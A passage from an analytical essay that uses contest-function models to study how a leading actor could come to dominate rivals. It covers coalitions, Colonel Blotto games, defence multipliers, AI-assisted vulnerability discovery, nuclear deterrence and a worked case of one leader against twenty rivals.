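The calculation behind this decision is also useful in larger models. Under the difference form, extra effort raises a side's chance of winning, p, at a rate of k·p·(1 − p), which peaks at k/4 when the sides are level. For the side that values the prize at 100, a unit of effort is then worth 0.04 × 100/4 = 1, which is what it costs. At any other p it is worth less, so this side can never gain by fighting.

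With the same prizes and the ratio form at m = 1, the first side would spend 64 and the second 16. The weaker side would win 20 per cent of the time, but after subtracting its effort it would gain only 4 units on average, less than it gets by giving up under the difference form.

The two sides in this example are equally good at fighting, and one gives up because it cares less about the prize. A small country defending its independence may care far more than the large one attacking it. So it is only safe to assume the weaker side will be discouraged when it has no more at stake than the stronger side.

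### A narrow corridor for two sides

Discouragement can also build up over time. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a long contest between a state and its society, in which each side invests in power that decays without upkeep. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) describes their model and extends it to any number of actors.

Both models use the difference form, so the incentive to gain power is strongest between close rivals. Adding power quickly also takes disproportionately more resources than adding it slowly. If the state and society start with fairly equal power, each therefore has a strong reason to keep up, and neither can easily get far ahead of the other. Economists call this the *Red Queen effect*, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If one side starts far ahead, the other gains little from each extra unit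 of power and eventually stops investing.

Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the set of starting points that lead to equality. In their model, a state that dominates its society ends up weaker than a state that has to compete with society, because a ruler without rivals has little reason to build more power.

### Why equality may fail among many

Papazyan's main result is that the corridor closes when there are too many actors. Each of N equally powerful actors has a 1 in N chance of winning the prize, so the gain from a little more power is k·(N − 1)/N².

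| Number of equal actors | (N − 1)/N² |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |

The cost of maintaining power doesn't fall in the same way. When the gain drops below this cost, actors let their power decay. They don't do so equally, because an actor slightly ahead has a better chance of winning and therefore a slightly stronger reason to keep investing. As the others fall back, this actor's incentive grows and theirs shrinks.

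In one of Papazyan's simulations, power has a maximum of 1, k is 4, and maintaining a high level of power has a marginal cost of 0.3. Suppose one actor has the maximum and all the others have 0.9. If there are two actors, extra power is worth 0.96 to each, well above its cost, and the follower catches up. With 13 actors, it is worth 0.39 to the leader but 0.27 to each follower, which is below the cost, so the leader maintains its power and the followers let theirs fall to zero.

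The same figures show how the corridor narrows. The table gives the minimum power, as a share of the leader's, that the followers need to catch up with a leader at the maximum. All the followers start at the same level.

| Number of actors | Power the followers need |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 12 | 95% |
| 13 | They fall behind from any level below the leader's |

Equality among 12 actors is stable against very small disturbances, but a 10 per cent gap would end it. A small edge can therefore become dominance without conquest or faster growth.

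A few powerful actors can stay equally powerful while everyone else has no power, because each of them faces only a few close rivals. Papazyan finds that dictatorships and sufficiently small oligarchies of this kind survive in societies of any size. A dictator needs more power in a large society than in a small one, because each powerless person keeps a tiny chance of winning and those chances add up.

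### What Papazyan's result rests on

Papazyan presents the result as an explanation for the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that every large group ends up controlled by a few. Papazyan also concludes that present trends towards inequality will not correct themselves. That conclusion goes further than the model can support, because Papazyan does not estimate the model's parameters from data, and changing any of several assumptions could reverse the result.

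Whether equality survives depends partly on the size of the prize. In the main model, a hundred actors compete for the same total prize as two. With k = 4 and a cost of 0.3, equality among a hundred could survive if the prize were about 7.6 times as large. A society with fifty times as many people might well have that much more to compete for. In an appendix, Papazyan lets the prize grow with the number of actors, and equality survives if it grows fast enough.

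The actors also care only about the present generation's prize, or at least are fairly impatient. If they are patient enough, Papazyan finds that equality at the maximum level of power becomes the only stable outcome, because reaching the maximum takes a temporary sacrifice and brings a lasting benefit. Many of the actors people worry about, such as states and large companies, plan decades ahead, so this case deserves more attention, although Papazyan regards it as uninteresting.

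Actors can also be equal with no power at all. If acquiring the first unit of power would leave an actor worse off, nobody will start. Having more actors makes this disarmed equality easier to sustain, because it lowers the gain from the first unit. With the simulation's figures, it is stable when there are five or more actors. It is still vulnerable, because if one of 13 actors somehow got 28 per cent of the maximum while the rest had nothing, that actor would gain by continuing to build.

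The choice of contest function also matters. Papazyan writes that the results hold for other functions under mild conditions, but the ratio form at m = 1 behaves differently, at least in a single contest. In Baik and colleagues' formula, each of N equal rivals spends (N − 1)V/N² on a prize of V. The incentive shrinks as the number of rivals grows, as in Papazyan's model, but here all the rivals spend less, stay equal and remain in the contest. For a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each and a hundred rivals spend about 1 each.

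*Ruling the Roost* (2024), an experiment with groups of six, suggests that the rules of the contest can matter more than the number of rivals. Where the rules allowed patronage, the top player won almost half of the prizes and the bottom player 2 per cent. Without patronage, the top player won 20 per cent and the bottom player 13 per cent, and winning made a player less likely to win later. Even with patronage, inequality was less extreme than the theory had predicted.

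### What rivals gain by combining

Papazyan's actors cannot form coalitions, and neither can the rivals in most of the models above. Contest functions can show the effect of combining. Suppose a leader has 3 units of capability and faces five rivals with 1 unit each. If the rivals compete separately under the ratio form, the leader's chance of winning is 3ᵐ/(3ᵐ + 5). If they combine and their capabilities add together, it is 3ᵐ/(3ᵐ + 5ᵐ).

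| m | Leader's chance against separate rivals | Leader's chance against a united group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 44% |
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 94% | 11% |

At m = 1 the contest is a raffle, and pooling tickets does not change anyone's chances. Below 1, the rivals do better apart. When m is well above 1, the leader will almost certainly beat divided rivals but lose to united ones. A steep contest function is therefore not enough to show that a leader will dominate. There must also be a reason why the rivals will not combine, or cannot do so in time.

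Rivals rarely combine their full capability, because armies speak different languages and companies use different software. The five allies remain the favourites as long as poor coordination leaves them more than 60 per cent of their combined capability. At exactly 60 per cent, with m = 4, the leader's chance of winning rises from 11 per cent to 50 per cent. The table also assumes that the leader has to face the whole group at once. A leader that can take on its opponents separately, as in the Lanchester example of ten small forces, never faces their combined strength.

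Each ally also has a reason to leave the effort to the others. Suppose a leader and five allies compete at m = 1 for a prize of 100, with no limit on what anyone can spend, and the allies will share the prize equally if they win. Each ally gets only 20 from a victory but bears all of its own spending. The leader spends about 14, the five allies together spend less than 3, and the allies win one time in six. If the allies acted as a single player, each side would spend 25 and the allies would win half the time.

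People in experiments often contribute much more than this. Abbink, in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, reports that when group members could punish each other after seeing who had contributed, the losses from conflict reached 869 per cent of the predicted level. Groups that can watch and punish their members may stop them from holding back, but they may then spend more on the fight than winning is worth.

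### How the spoils divide a coalition

Victorious alliances often fight over the spoils, as Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) note in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*. If five allies win 100 units and then fight over them at m = 1, each spends 16 units and wins 20 on average, so the victory is worth only 4 units to each. A potential ally who foresees this has little reason to join.

The leader can exploit this weakness by persuading allies to change sides. Suppose m = 4 and one of the five allies does so. The contest is then 4 units against 4, and the leader's chance of winning rises from 11 to 50 per cent. If a second ally follows, it rises to 89 per cent. Each defection matters more when the contest function is steeper.

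The leader can afford to bribe an ally to change sides. The switch raises the leader's chance of winning by 39 percentage points, which is worth about 39 units when the prize is 100. An ally that expects the coalition to fight over the prize gives up only about 3.5 units by switching, which is the 4 units it expects from that fight multiplied by the coalition's 89 per cent chance of winning. An ally that trusts the others to share equally gives up about 18. A bribe between those two figures would work if the allies expect to fight over the prize, but might not if they have agreed in advance how to share it. The ally also has to trust the leader to pay after winning, when the leader no longer needs its help.

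Economists have no general theory of which alliances will form. Skaperdas reviews some models that predict a single grand alliance, others that predict several smaller ones, and a three-country model in which the alliances that form depend on the contest function. There is also little experimental evidence. Abbink describes a study by Smith and colleagues in which six people could attack each other at any time, and forming groups had no significant effect on how much wealth survived. Results varied so much between the few sessions that the study could easily have missed an effect.

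### Rivals who meet on many fronts

Most rivals compete in several places at once, as when parties contest many constituencies or companies sell many products. Economists study such cases with *Colonel Blotto games*, named after an imaginary officer who has to divide his troops among several battlefields without knowing where the enemy will send theirs.

Suppose one side has 110 units, the other has 100, and there are ten fronts of equal value. The side with more units on a front always wins it. If both spread their forces evenly, the stronger side has 11 units to the weaker side's 10 on every front and wins them all. But if only the stronger side spreads evenly, the weaker side can abandon one front, put about 11.1 units on each of the others, and win those nine.

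Both sides therefore need to be unpredictable. The stronger side's best plan is to vary the number of units on each front at random, so that every number from 0 to 22 is equally likely and the total is always 110. If the weaker side places b units on a front, it then wins that front with probability b/22. Since it has 100 units, it wins an average of 100/22, or about 4.5, fronts however it divides them. It can also guarantee that average by abandoning fronts at random and varying its forces on the rest.

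When there are several fronts and the stronger side's edge, e, is not too large, it wins an average share of 1 − 1/(2e). The table compares this with a single contest at m = 1.

| Edge | Share of fronts won by the stronger side | Chance of winning one contest at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 55% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 83% | 75% |

Even though each front is as decisive as possible, a side with a 10 per cent edge wins only 55 per cent of them. Many fronts protect the weaker side because it can choose where to concentrate its strength. An analyst who assumes the whole struggle is as decisive as a single front would badly overestimate the leader's advantage.

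This protection depends on secrecy. If the stronger side can see where its opponent's 100 units are before placing its own 110, it can send slightly more to every front and win all ten. If the weaker side can see that the stronger side has spread its units evenly, it can win nine. Better intelligence can therefore matter much more than a 10 per cent edge in forces. The averages are also a poor guide to contests in which one side gains nothing unless it wins a majority of fronts, or all of them.

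Rivals can get some of the benefits of a coalition by attacking on separate fronts. Suppose the leader with 3 units has to defend five places, and each of its five rivals attacks a different one with 1 unit at the same time. The leader needs slightly more than 1 unit to hold a place, so it can hold only two. The rivals don't have to pool their forces or agree on how to share the spoils, because each keeps what it takes. But they have to attack at the same time, because otherwise the leader could move its whole force from one place to the next and outnumber each of them three to one.

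## Defence, deterrence and limits on what an edge can win

In the last example, the leader needed slightly more than 1 unit to hold a place against an attacker with 1 unit. Defenders often need much less, because they know the ground and can fight from behind walls. So a weaker rival may be safe even from a leader several times as strong.

### The defence multiplier

The *defence multiplier*, d, is the number of units of attacking capability that it takes to match one unit of defending capability. If the attacker has A units and the defender has D, the ratio form gives the attacker a chance of winning of

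p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + (d·D)ᵐ)

The attacker has an even chance of winning when it is d times as strong as the defender, whatever the value of m. The table shows the attacker's chances when d is 3.

| Attacker's strength relative to the defender | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 2.7 | 45% | 37% | 11% |
| 3.3 | 55% | 62% | 87% |
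| 6 | 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The multiplier sets how strong an attacker must be before it is likely to win, and decisiveness (m) sets how sharply its chances rise around that point. At m = 20, a defender facing an attacker twice as strong is almost perfectly safe. But if the attacker is 2.7 times as strong, growing another 22 per cent raises its chance of winning from 11 to 87 per cent. A long record of failed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defender will stay safe while the attacker is growing.

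A defence multiplier makes conquest even less attractive than it looks from these chances, because a failed attacker may lose everything it has. In the all-or-nothing wars of Dziubiński and colleagues, an attacker gains on average only if it is more than d to the power m/(m − 1) times as strong as the defender. With d = 3, it must be more than 9 times as strong at m = 2, 3.9 times at m = 5 and 3.2 times at m = 20. At m = 2, an attacker four times as strong as the defender wins 64 per cent of the time but on average still ends up with less than it started with.

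The defence multiplier applies to capability, while the constant for better ground or fighting skill multiplies the odds. Cunningham uses a constant that multiplies the odds in notes on attack and defence. An analyst who borrows a "threefold advantage" from another paper therefore has to check whether it multiplies capability or the odds.

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. This is the defence multiplier measured in money, but the ratio depends on how sure of winning the attacker wants to be. With d = 3 and m = 2, an attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance and nine times for a 90 per cent chance.

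### When both sides invest more

Military planners have long used the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to break through. The rule applies at the point of attack, so an attacker with no overall advantage can still satisfy it somewhere. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens to this opportunity when both sides grow.

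In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its forces evenly along a front because it does not know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each one. Suppose the front has ten points, each point has room for 1 unit from each side, and the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one. The table gives the results when both sides have equal forces.

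| Units on each side | Attacking units that break through | Share of the attacking force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0% |

When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can send more troops through gaps in the defence, but the defender benefits later, once it has enough troops to cover every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest that the German invasion of France in 1940 might have gone notably better for the defenders if both sides had invested twice as much. France had not extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. In Normandy in 1944, the Allies used deception to make the Germans spread out, and were close to the limit of how many troops they could land on a beach. With much larger forces on both sides,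 the Germans could have defended every likely landing site more easily.

Software works similarly in their second model. A program has a fixed number of flaws, each side finds some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, and falls to zero if each finds all ten.

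The early advantage to attackers depends on measuring success by the number of troops or flaws that get through. Measured as a share of the attacker's effort, success falls from the start in both models. The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who needs only one way in cares whether any flaw remains, so defenders gain very little until they have found almost all the flaws. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990 at random, the attacker still has about ten to use.

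Garfinkel and Dafoe expect their pattern where a fully covered point is safe and a defender can cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 200 of 1,000. The ship cannot stop the rest by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

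The ratio form with a fixed multiplier d can't represent any of this, because doubling both sides' investment leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Where growth could fill the gaps in a defence, the analyst should let d depend on how much both sides invest.

Later papers question whether defenders will benefit in practice. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result holds only if organisations invest in defence. In the program with ten flaws, if attackers improve from finding one flaw to finding all ten while a hospital's technicians still find one, the number of usable flaws rises from 0.9 to 9. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models cyberattacks in which the attacker's AI also makes the defender's investments less effective. The defence multiplier then falls as the attacker improves, but each further improvement reduces it by less.

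Cunningham distinguishes between defenders who can plug a hole and those who can only watch it. Better tools for finding holes help the first group, who eventually plug them all, but hurt the second. If guards can watch only 10 entrances and both sides know of 12, two are left unguarded. If better tools reveal 120 entrances to both sides, 110 are left unguarded.

A stronger defence can leave states worse off if it only turns easy conquest into moderately difficult conquest. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2021), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one. In that middle range, states spend heavily on deterring attacks, and the wars that do happen are long and destructive.

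### Finding flaws and fixing them

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can get some defenders much closer to finding every flaw. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one version of the Firefox browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and argues that defenders can at last find them all.

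Even after many fixes, we can't tell how many flaws are left in a program just by counting the fixes. One way to estimate the total is to run two independent searches and compare the results. If each finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200. If only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. Two similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

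Garfinkel and Dafoe note that this tendency to find the same flaws helps defenders. A company that searches its code before its attackers do, using the same model, will find most of the flaws they would. Holley makes the related argument that attackers benefit from a gap between what machines can find easily and what people can find with months of work. By the same reasoning, an attacker with a better private model keeps an advantage over everyone who relies on public ones.

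Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search by Anthropic and about 50 partners that found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but some overworked maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using a related tool to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

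In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. If a project finds 100 flaws a week and can fix 20, it has 800 known but unfixed flaws after ten weeks. Better search on both sides can therefore favour attackers for longer than the model implies.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts Anthropic's account in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He finds the lack of fixes suspicious, objects that Anthropic has not released the details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated as serious in open-source projects. They confirmed 91 per cent as real but only 62 per cent as serious. This supports the existence of a large backlog, but not the model's severity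 ratings. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good, attackers can probably find many of the same flaws already.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. But even a successful cyberattack may win little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (RAND, 2026), Sulmeyer argues that such attacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results, had to work within complicated secrecy rules and had too few experts. He expects AI to remove mainly the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important of the three limits.

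### A discovery that exposes many systems at once

Most software flaws affect one program, but much of the internet relies on the same few cryptographic methods. Someone who broke one of these methods could get past many defences at once, including those of organisations that had fixed every flaw in their own code.

Something close to this happened in December 2026. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly, and they withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies brought forward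 their switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

If only one actor had made the discovery and kept it secret, it might have had a large advantage over everyone else, even if their other capabilities were similar. But two companies found such weaknesses within months, which suggests that this kind of lead is hard to keep. If each of five other labs independently has a 20 per cent chance of making the same discovery within a year, the chance that none of them does is only 33 per cent.

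A second discoverer doesn't protect anyone by itself, because two criminal groups with the same secret would be worse than one. In this case, people were protected because the companies warned the government and organisations had a replacement to switch to. The case is also a biased sample, because the public would not hear of a finder who stayed silent. The companies did not publish exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell whether one was ahead by days or by months.

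The time needed to switch to post-quantum cryptography now matters more than who was first. If an attacker finds the weaknesses four months after the companies' announcement, an organisation that takes seven months to switch is exposed for three months, while one that takes three years is exposed for 32 months. Three days before the announcement, eight large technology firms had backed the government's call for a faster switch, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

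### Deterrence by retaliation

A state that cannot stop an attack may still prevent one by threatening to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, a country keeps enough weapons safe from a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage afterwards. It does not need to match its opponent's strength to do this.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike becomes worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys every weapon that could retaliate, H the harm from retaliation and I the cost of attacking. The attacker gains on average only if it values victory at more than

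V = [I + (1 − π)·H] / π

A larger arsenal helps the attacker only to the extent that it raises π. Suppose the weaker state has ten hidden weapons, any one of which would cause harm of 1,000 if it survived, and the attack itself costs 10. The table assumes that the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each weapon.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all ten | Value of victory that makes an attack worthwhile |
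|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 35% | 1,900 |
| 95% | 60% | 690 |
| 99% | 90% | 120 |

A state with ten weapons is well protected against an enemy that can destroy half of them, or even nine in ten if the prize is modest. This protection disappears quickly as the share the enemy can destroy approaches 100%.

Missile defence can have the same effect. If the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the weapons on the ground and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest in flight, each weapon has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. Together, two imperfect systems move the attacker from the second row of the table to the last. A better defence for the stronger side can therefore make its rival less safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts that, for this reason, both Cold War superpowers saw anti-missile systems as a danger to the balance.

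A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a country's survival is at stake but much less so over one island or one stolen design. The leader may therefore gain a great deal over many rounds by taking small things, none of which is worth a nuclear war.

### Advances that could remove the protection

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how AI could undermine a country's ability to retaliate. Better intelligence could reveal the positions of its missiles and submarines, and fast autonomous weapons could destroy its command systems before it could respond. They also worry that AI advice in military decisions could make war more likely.

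The table's assumption of independence matters here. Building more submarines helps if each has its own chance of escaping, but if one new sensor can find them all, ten are hardly safer than one. A country is better protected if it keeps different kinds of weapons, so that no single discovery exposes them all, just as organisations with different kinds of cryptography would not all fail together.

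Replacing an exposed weapon also takes far longer than replacing software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due for completion in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up research, an opponent might find a weakness in a design long before its owner can build a replacement. The paper adds that AI should also help the owner invent new ways to retaliate, though at the risk of an arms race.

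Some analysts would protect retaliation by automating it, as the Soviet Union partly did with a system called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against this. Automation could guarantee a response even if a first strike destroyed the country's leadership, and AI might detect real attacks more reliably. But a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false, and an automatic system might have treated it as real.

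*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that deterrence fails completely in a race to artificial general intelligence, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and leave it no way to strike back. This dominance is an assumption of the model. A leader with far better AI would still face the loser's hidden submarines on the first day, and would have to find or disable nearly all of them before the loser could no longer deter it.

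Deterrence can also fail because of a misjudgement, even when capabilities have not changed. Satellites can count missile silos, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count and that rivals will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power. In the table, a leader who believes it can destroy 99 per cent of the weapons, when it can actually destroy 90 per cent, would attack for a prize of 200 and face retaliation about two times in three.

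### Ceilings

More capability is useless once a task leaves no room for improvement. In noughts and crosses, for example, the best player can only draw with a careful child. If capability above 100 units adds nothing in some contest, an actor with 400 units has no advantage over one with 100, and only a twofold advantage over one with 50.

Which side benefits from a ceiling on skill depends on the task. Cunningham compares two contests between a forger and an inspector. Perfect skill on both sides favours the inspector if the inspector can test the property that matters, such as whether a bridge part bears its load. It favours the forger if the inspector can judge only by appearance, as with a faked historical document, because a perfect fake looks the same as a real one.

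The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines the limits on what an edge can win in war. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example of the Me 262, a German jet fighter of 1945 that was about nine times as lethal as its American opponent. Under Lanchester's square law, slightly more than three times as many ordinary planes would beat it. The report suggests that a nine-to-one edge is about the best a side can achieve against a sophisticated enemy.

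The report also estimates that a modern Chinese jet with a pilot could cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. For the price of 300 such jets, a country could buy about 1,400 robots, and just over 900 would be enough to overcome a ninefold disadvantage in quality. The ceiling on quality advantages is the weakest part of this argument, because it comes from aircraft that people designed and flew. If the ceiling holds, the advantage moves from the side with the best designs to the side with the most factories, and a small country with neither would not benefit.

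Missing information also limits what an edge in capability can win. Burdette and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse data it doesn't have, and that AI can help an army hide by coordinating decoys and false radio traffic. They add that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But approximate answers are often good enough, so NP-hardness supports their argument less than it might seem to. Hiding from a better-equipped opponent is therefore more dependable when it denies the opponent information than when it only makes the calculation harder.

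Physical bottlenecks limit how fast an actor can use a lead. A company might design a better drone in a day and still wait months for motors and batteries. If rivals can copy the design in that time, the company loses its lead before it has built any drones. Bottlenecks protect rivals less when the leader already owns the factories, or when an attack needs only software.

An actor that wins also has to hold what it has taken. Van Evera, who judges that conquest is almost never easier than defence, counts both taking and holding territory as part of attack. Suppose a leader with 20 units conquers rivals one at a time, gains 2 usable units from each and needs 3 to keep each one under control. Even if it loses nothing in the fighting, five conquests leave it with only 15 units to use elsewhere. If automated surveillance meant it needed only 1 unit to control each rival, the same five conquests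 would leave it with 25, and each victory would make the next one easier.

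## A worked assessment with one strong actor and twenty weaker ones

Suppose a leader has 1.3 units of capability and each of twenty rivals has 1 unit. These numbers are made up for illustration. The leader has an edge of 1.3 over each rival but only 6.1 per cent of all capability (1.3 out of 21.3), so capability is clearly diffused, though not necessarily balanced.

### Four ways to fight

Let e be the leader's edge and m the decisiveness. Under the ratio form, the leader's chance of winning is

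- against one rival: eᵐ / (eᵐ + 1)
- in a single contest of all against all: eᵐ / (eᵐ + 20)
- against all twenty united: eᵐ / (eᵐ + 20ᵐ)
- against the twenty one by one: the product of (e + n)ᵐ / [(e + n)ᵐ + 1] for n = 0, 1, 2, … 19

In the last formula, which Dziubiński and colleagues use for a series of wars, n is the number of rivals already beaten. The formula assumes that the leader fights its rivals one at a time, captures everything each loser had, and loses nothing in its victories.

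| Leader's chance of winning | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against one rival | 57% | 69% | 93% |
| All against all | 6% | 10% | 41% |
| Against all twenty united | 6% | 0.03% | practically nil |
| Against the twenty one by one, with full capture | 6% | 60% | 93% |

At m = 1, the last three rows are the same because the leader's chance of taking everything always equals its share of all capability. In the one-by-one case, the formula becomes

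1.3/2.3 × 2.3/3.3 × 3.3/4.3 × … × 20.3/21.3

and everything cancels except 1.3/21.3. An analyst who sets m = 1 will therefore find that alliances make no difference, and neither does picking off rivals one at a time.

At m = 3, the leader has a 69 per cent chance of winning its first fight. If it wins, it has 2.3 units and a 92 per cent chance of winning the second fight. If it wins that too, its chance in the third is 97 per cent. Most of the danger is in the first fight. A leader that survives it has an 87 per cent chance of winning the other nineteen, so its chance of winning all twenty is 60 per cent. If the twenty unite, the leader's chance of beating them is about one in 3,600.

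As in the earlier example of a leader and five rivals, whether the balance holds depends on decisiveness and, to a large extent, on whether the rivals fight together.

The twenty weaker actors don't all have to unite. Suppose they form ten pairs and the leader fights one pair after another. Compared with fighting the twenty one by one, the leader's chance of beating them all is unchanged at 6 per cent when m = 1, but lower when m = 3, at 16 per cent, and when m = 10, at about 1 per cent. Below m = 1, uniting helps the leader. At m = 0.5, the leader has a 20 per cent chance of beating the united twenty but only a 0.2 per cent chance of beating them one by one.

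### Whether the twenty would unite

Theory gives some reason to expect rivals to combine when combining helps. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that two of three players ally against the third only if the contest function has increasing returns. The weaker players tend to join against the strongest. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, also with three players, found that coalitions can form even when the members foresee that they will fight each other over the spoils after winning. Both results are for groups much smaller than twenty, where it is easier to see who has failed to help.

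Allies may also break their promises. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, cites one estimate that only 27 per cent of allied states fulfilled their commitments, and later work that put the figure near 75 per cent by looking at what each treaty required. Even at the lower rate, about five of the twenty would turn up, and at m = 3 the leader would beat five united rivals less than 2 per cent of the time. If each ally decided independently at that rate, the chance that no more than one turned up would also be under 2 per cent. But real allies watch each other, so a few early desertions could lead to many more.

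Geography can keep willing allies apart. Dziubiński and colleagues give the example of kingdoms in a line, where allies can pool their forces only if the attacker does not lie between them. Suppose the middle kingdom of 21 has 11 units of resources and the other twenty have 1 each. The middle kingdom has about a third of all resources, and an alliance on either side of it can have at most 10 units. At m = 10, the middle kingdom has a 72 per cent chance of beating both alliances in turn. If all twenty could join up, its chance of winning would be 0.3 per cent.

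### The leader's chance and the chance of hegemony

The table shows the leader's chance of winning, which is different from the chance that somebody ends up with everything. Suppose m = 3 and the leader loses its first fight. The rival who beat it now has 2.3 units, the same amount the leader would have had if it had won, and so has the same 87 per cent chance of defeating the other nineteen one by one.

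With full capture, whoever wins the first fight will probably take everything if it keeps attacking. The leader's edge mostly affects which actor that is, so removing the edge would not make this world safe. If all 21 actors were equal, one that attacked the others in turn would still succeed 41 per cent of the time at m = 3, compared with 60 per cent for an actor with an edge of 1.3.

### Changing one assumption at a time

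The one-by-one case is the most dangerous for the rivals, so it is a good place to test the other assumptions. Let c be the share of each loser's capability that the leader can use and d the defence multiplier. The leader's chance in each fight is then

(e + c·n)ᵐ / [(e + c·n)ᵐ + dᵐ]

and its chance of winning all twenty is again the product for n = 0 to 19. The first row of the table has e = 1.3, c = 1 and d = 1. Each of the other rows changes one of these.

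| Assumption changed | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 60% | 93% |
| No capture (c = 0) | 0.001% | 0.06% | 25% |
| Defence multiplier of 2 | 0.6% | 8% | 1% |
| Edge of 1.05 | 5.0% | 45% | 62% |
| Edge of 2 | 9.1% | 82% | 99.9% |
| Lead doubles to 2.6 before the first contest | 12% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At m = 1 and m = 3, removing capture changes the result most. Without capture, the leader has to win twenty fights with the same 1.3 units, and at m = 3 its chance of beating all twenty actors falls from 60 per cent to about one in 1,800. At m = 10, the defence multiplier matters most, because the leader needs 2 units for an even chance in the first fight and starts with only 1.3. The size of the leader's edge, which people usually argue about, matters less than either.

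The table leaves out whether the rivals unite, which has no effect at m = 1 but a larger effect than any of these changes at m = 3 and m = 10.

This ranking depends partly on how much each assumption is changed, and no capture at all is an extreme case. At m = 3, the leader's chance is 9 per cent if it can use a tenth of what it captures, 47 per cent if it can use half and 60 per cent if it can use everything. Most of the increase occurs as the usable share rises from nothing to half, so a conqueror who wastes much of what it captures may be nearly as dangerous as one who wastes nothing.

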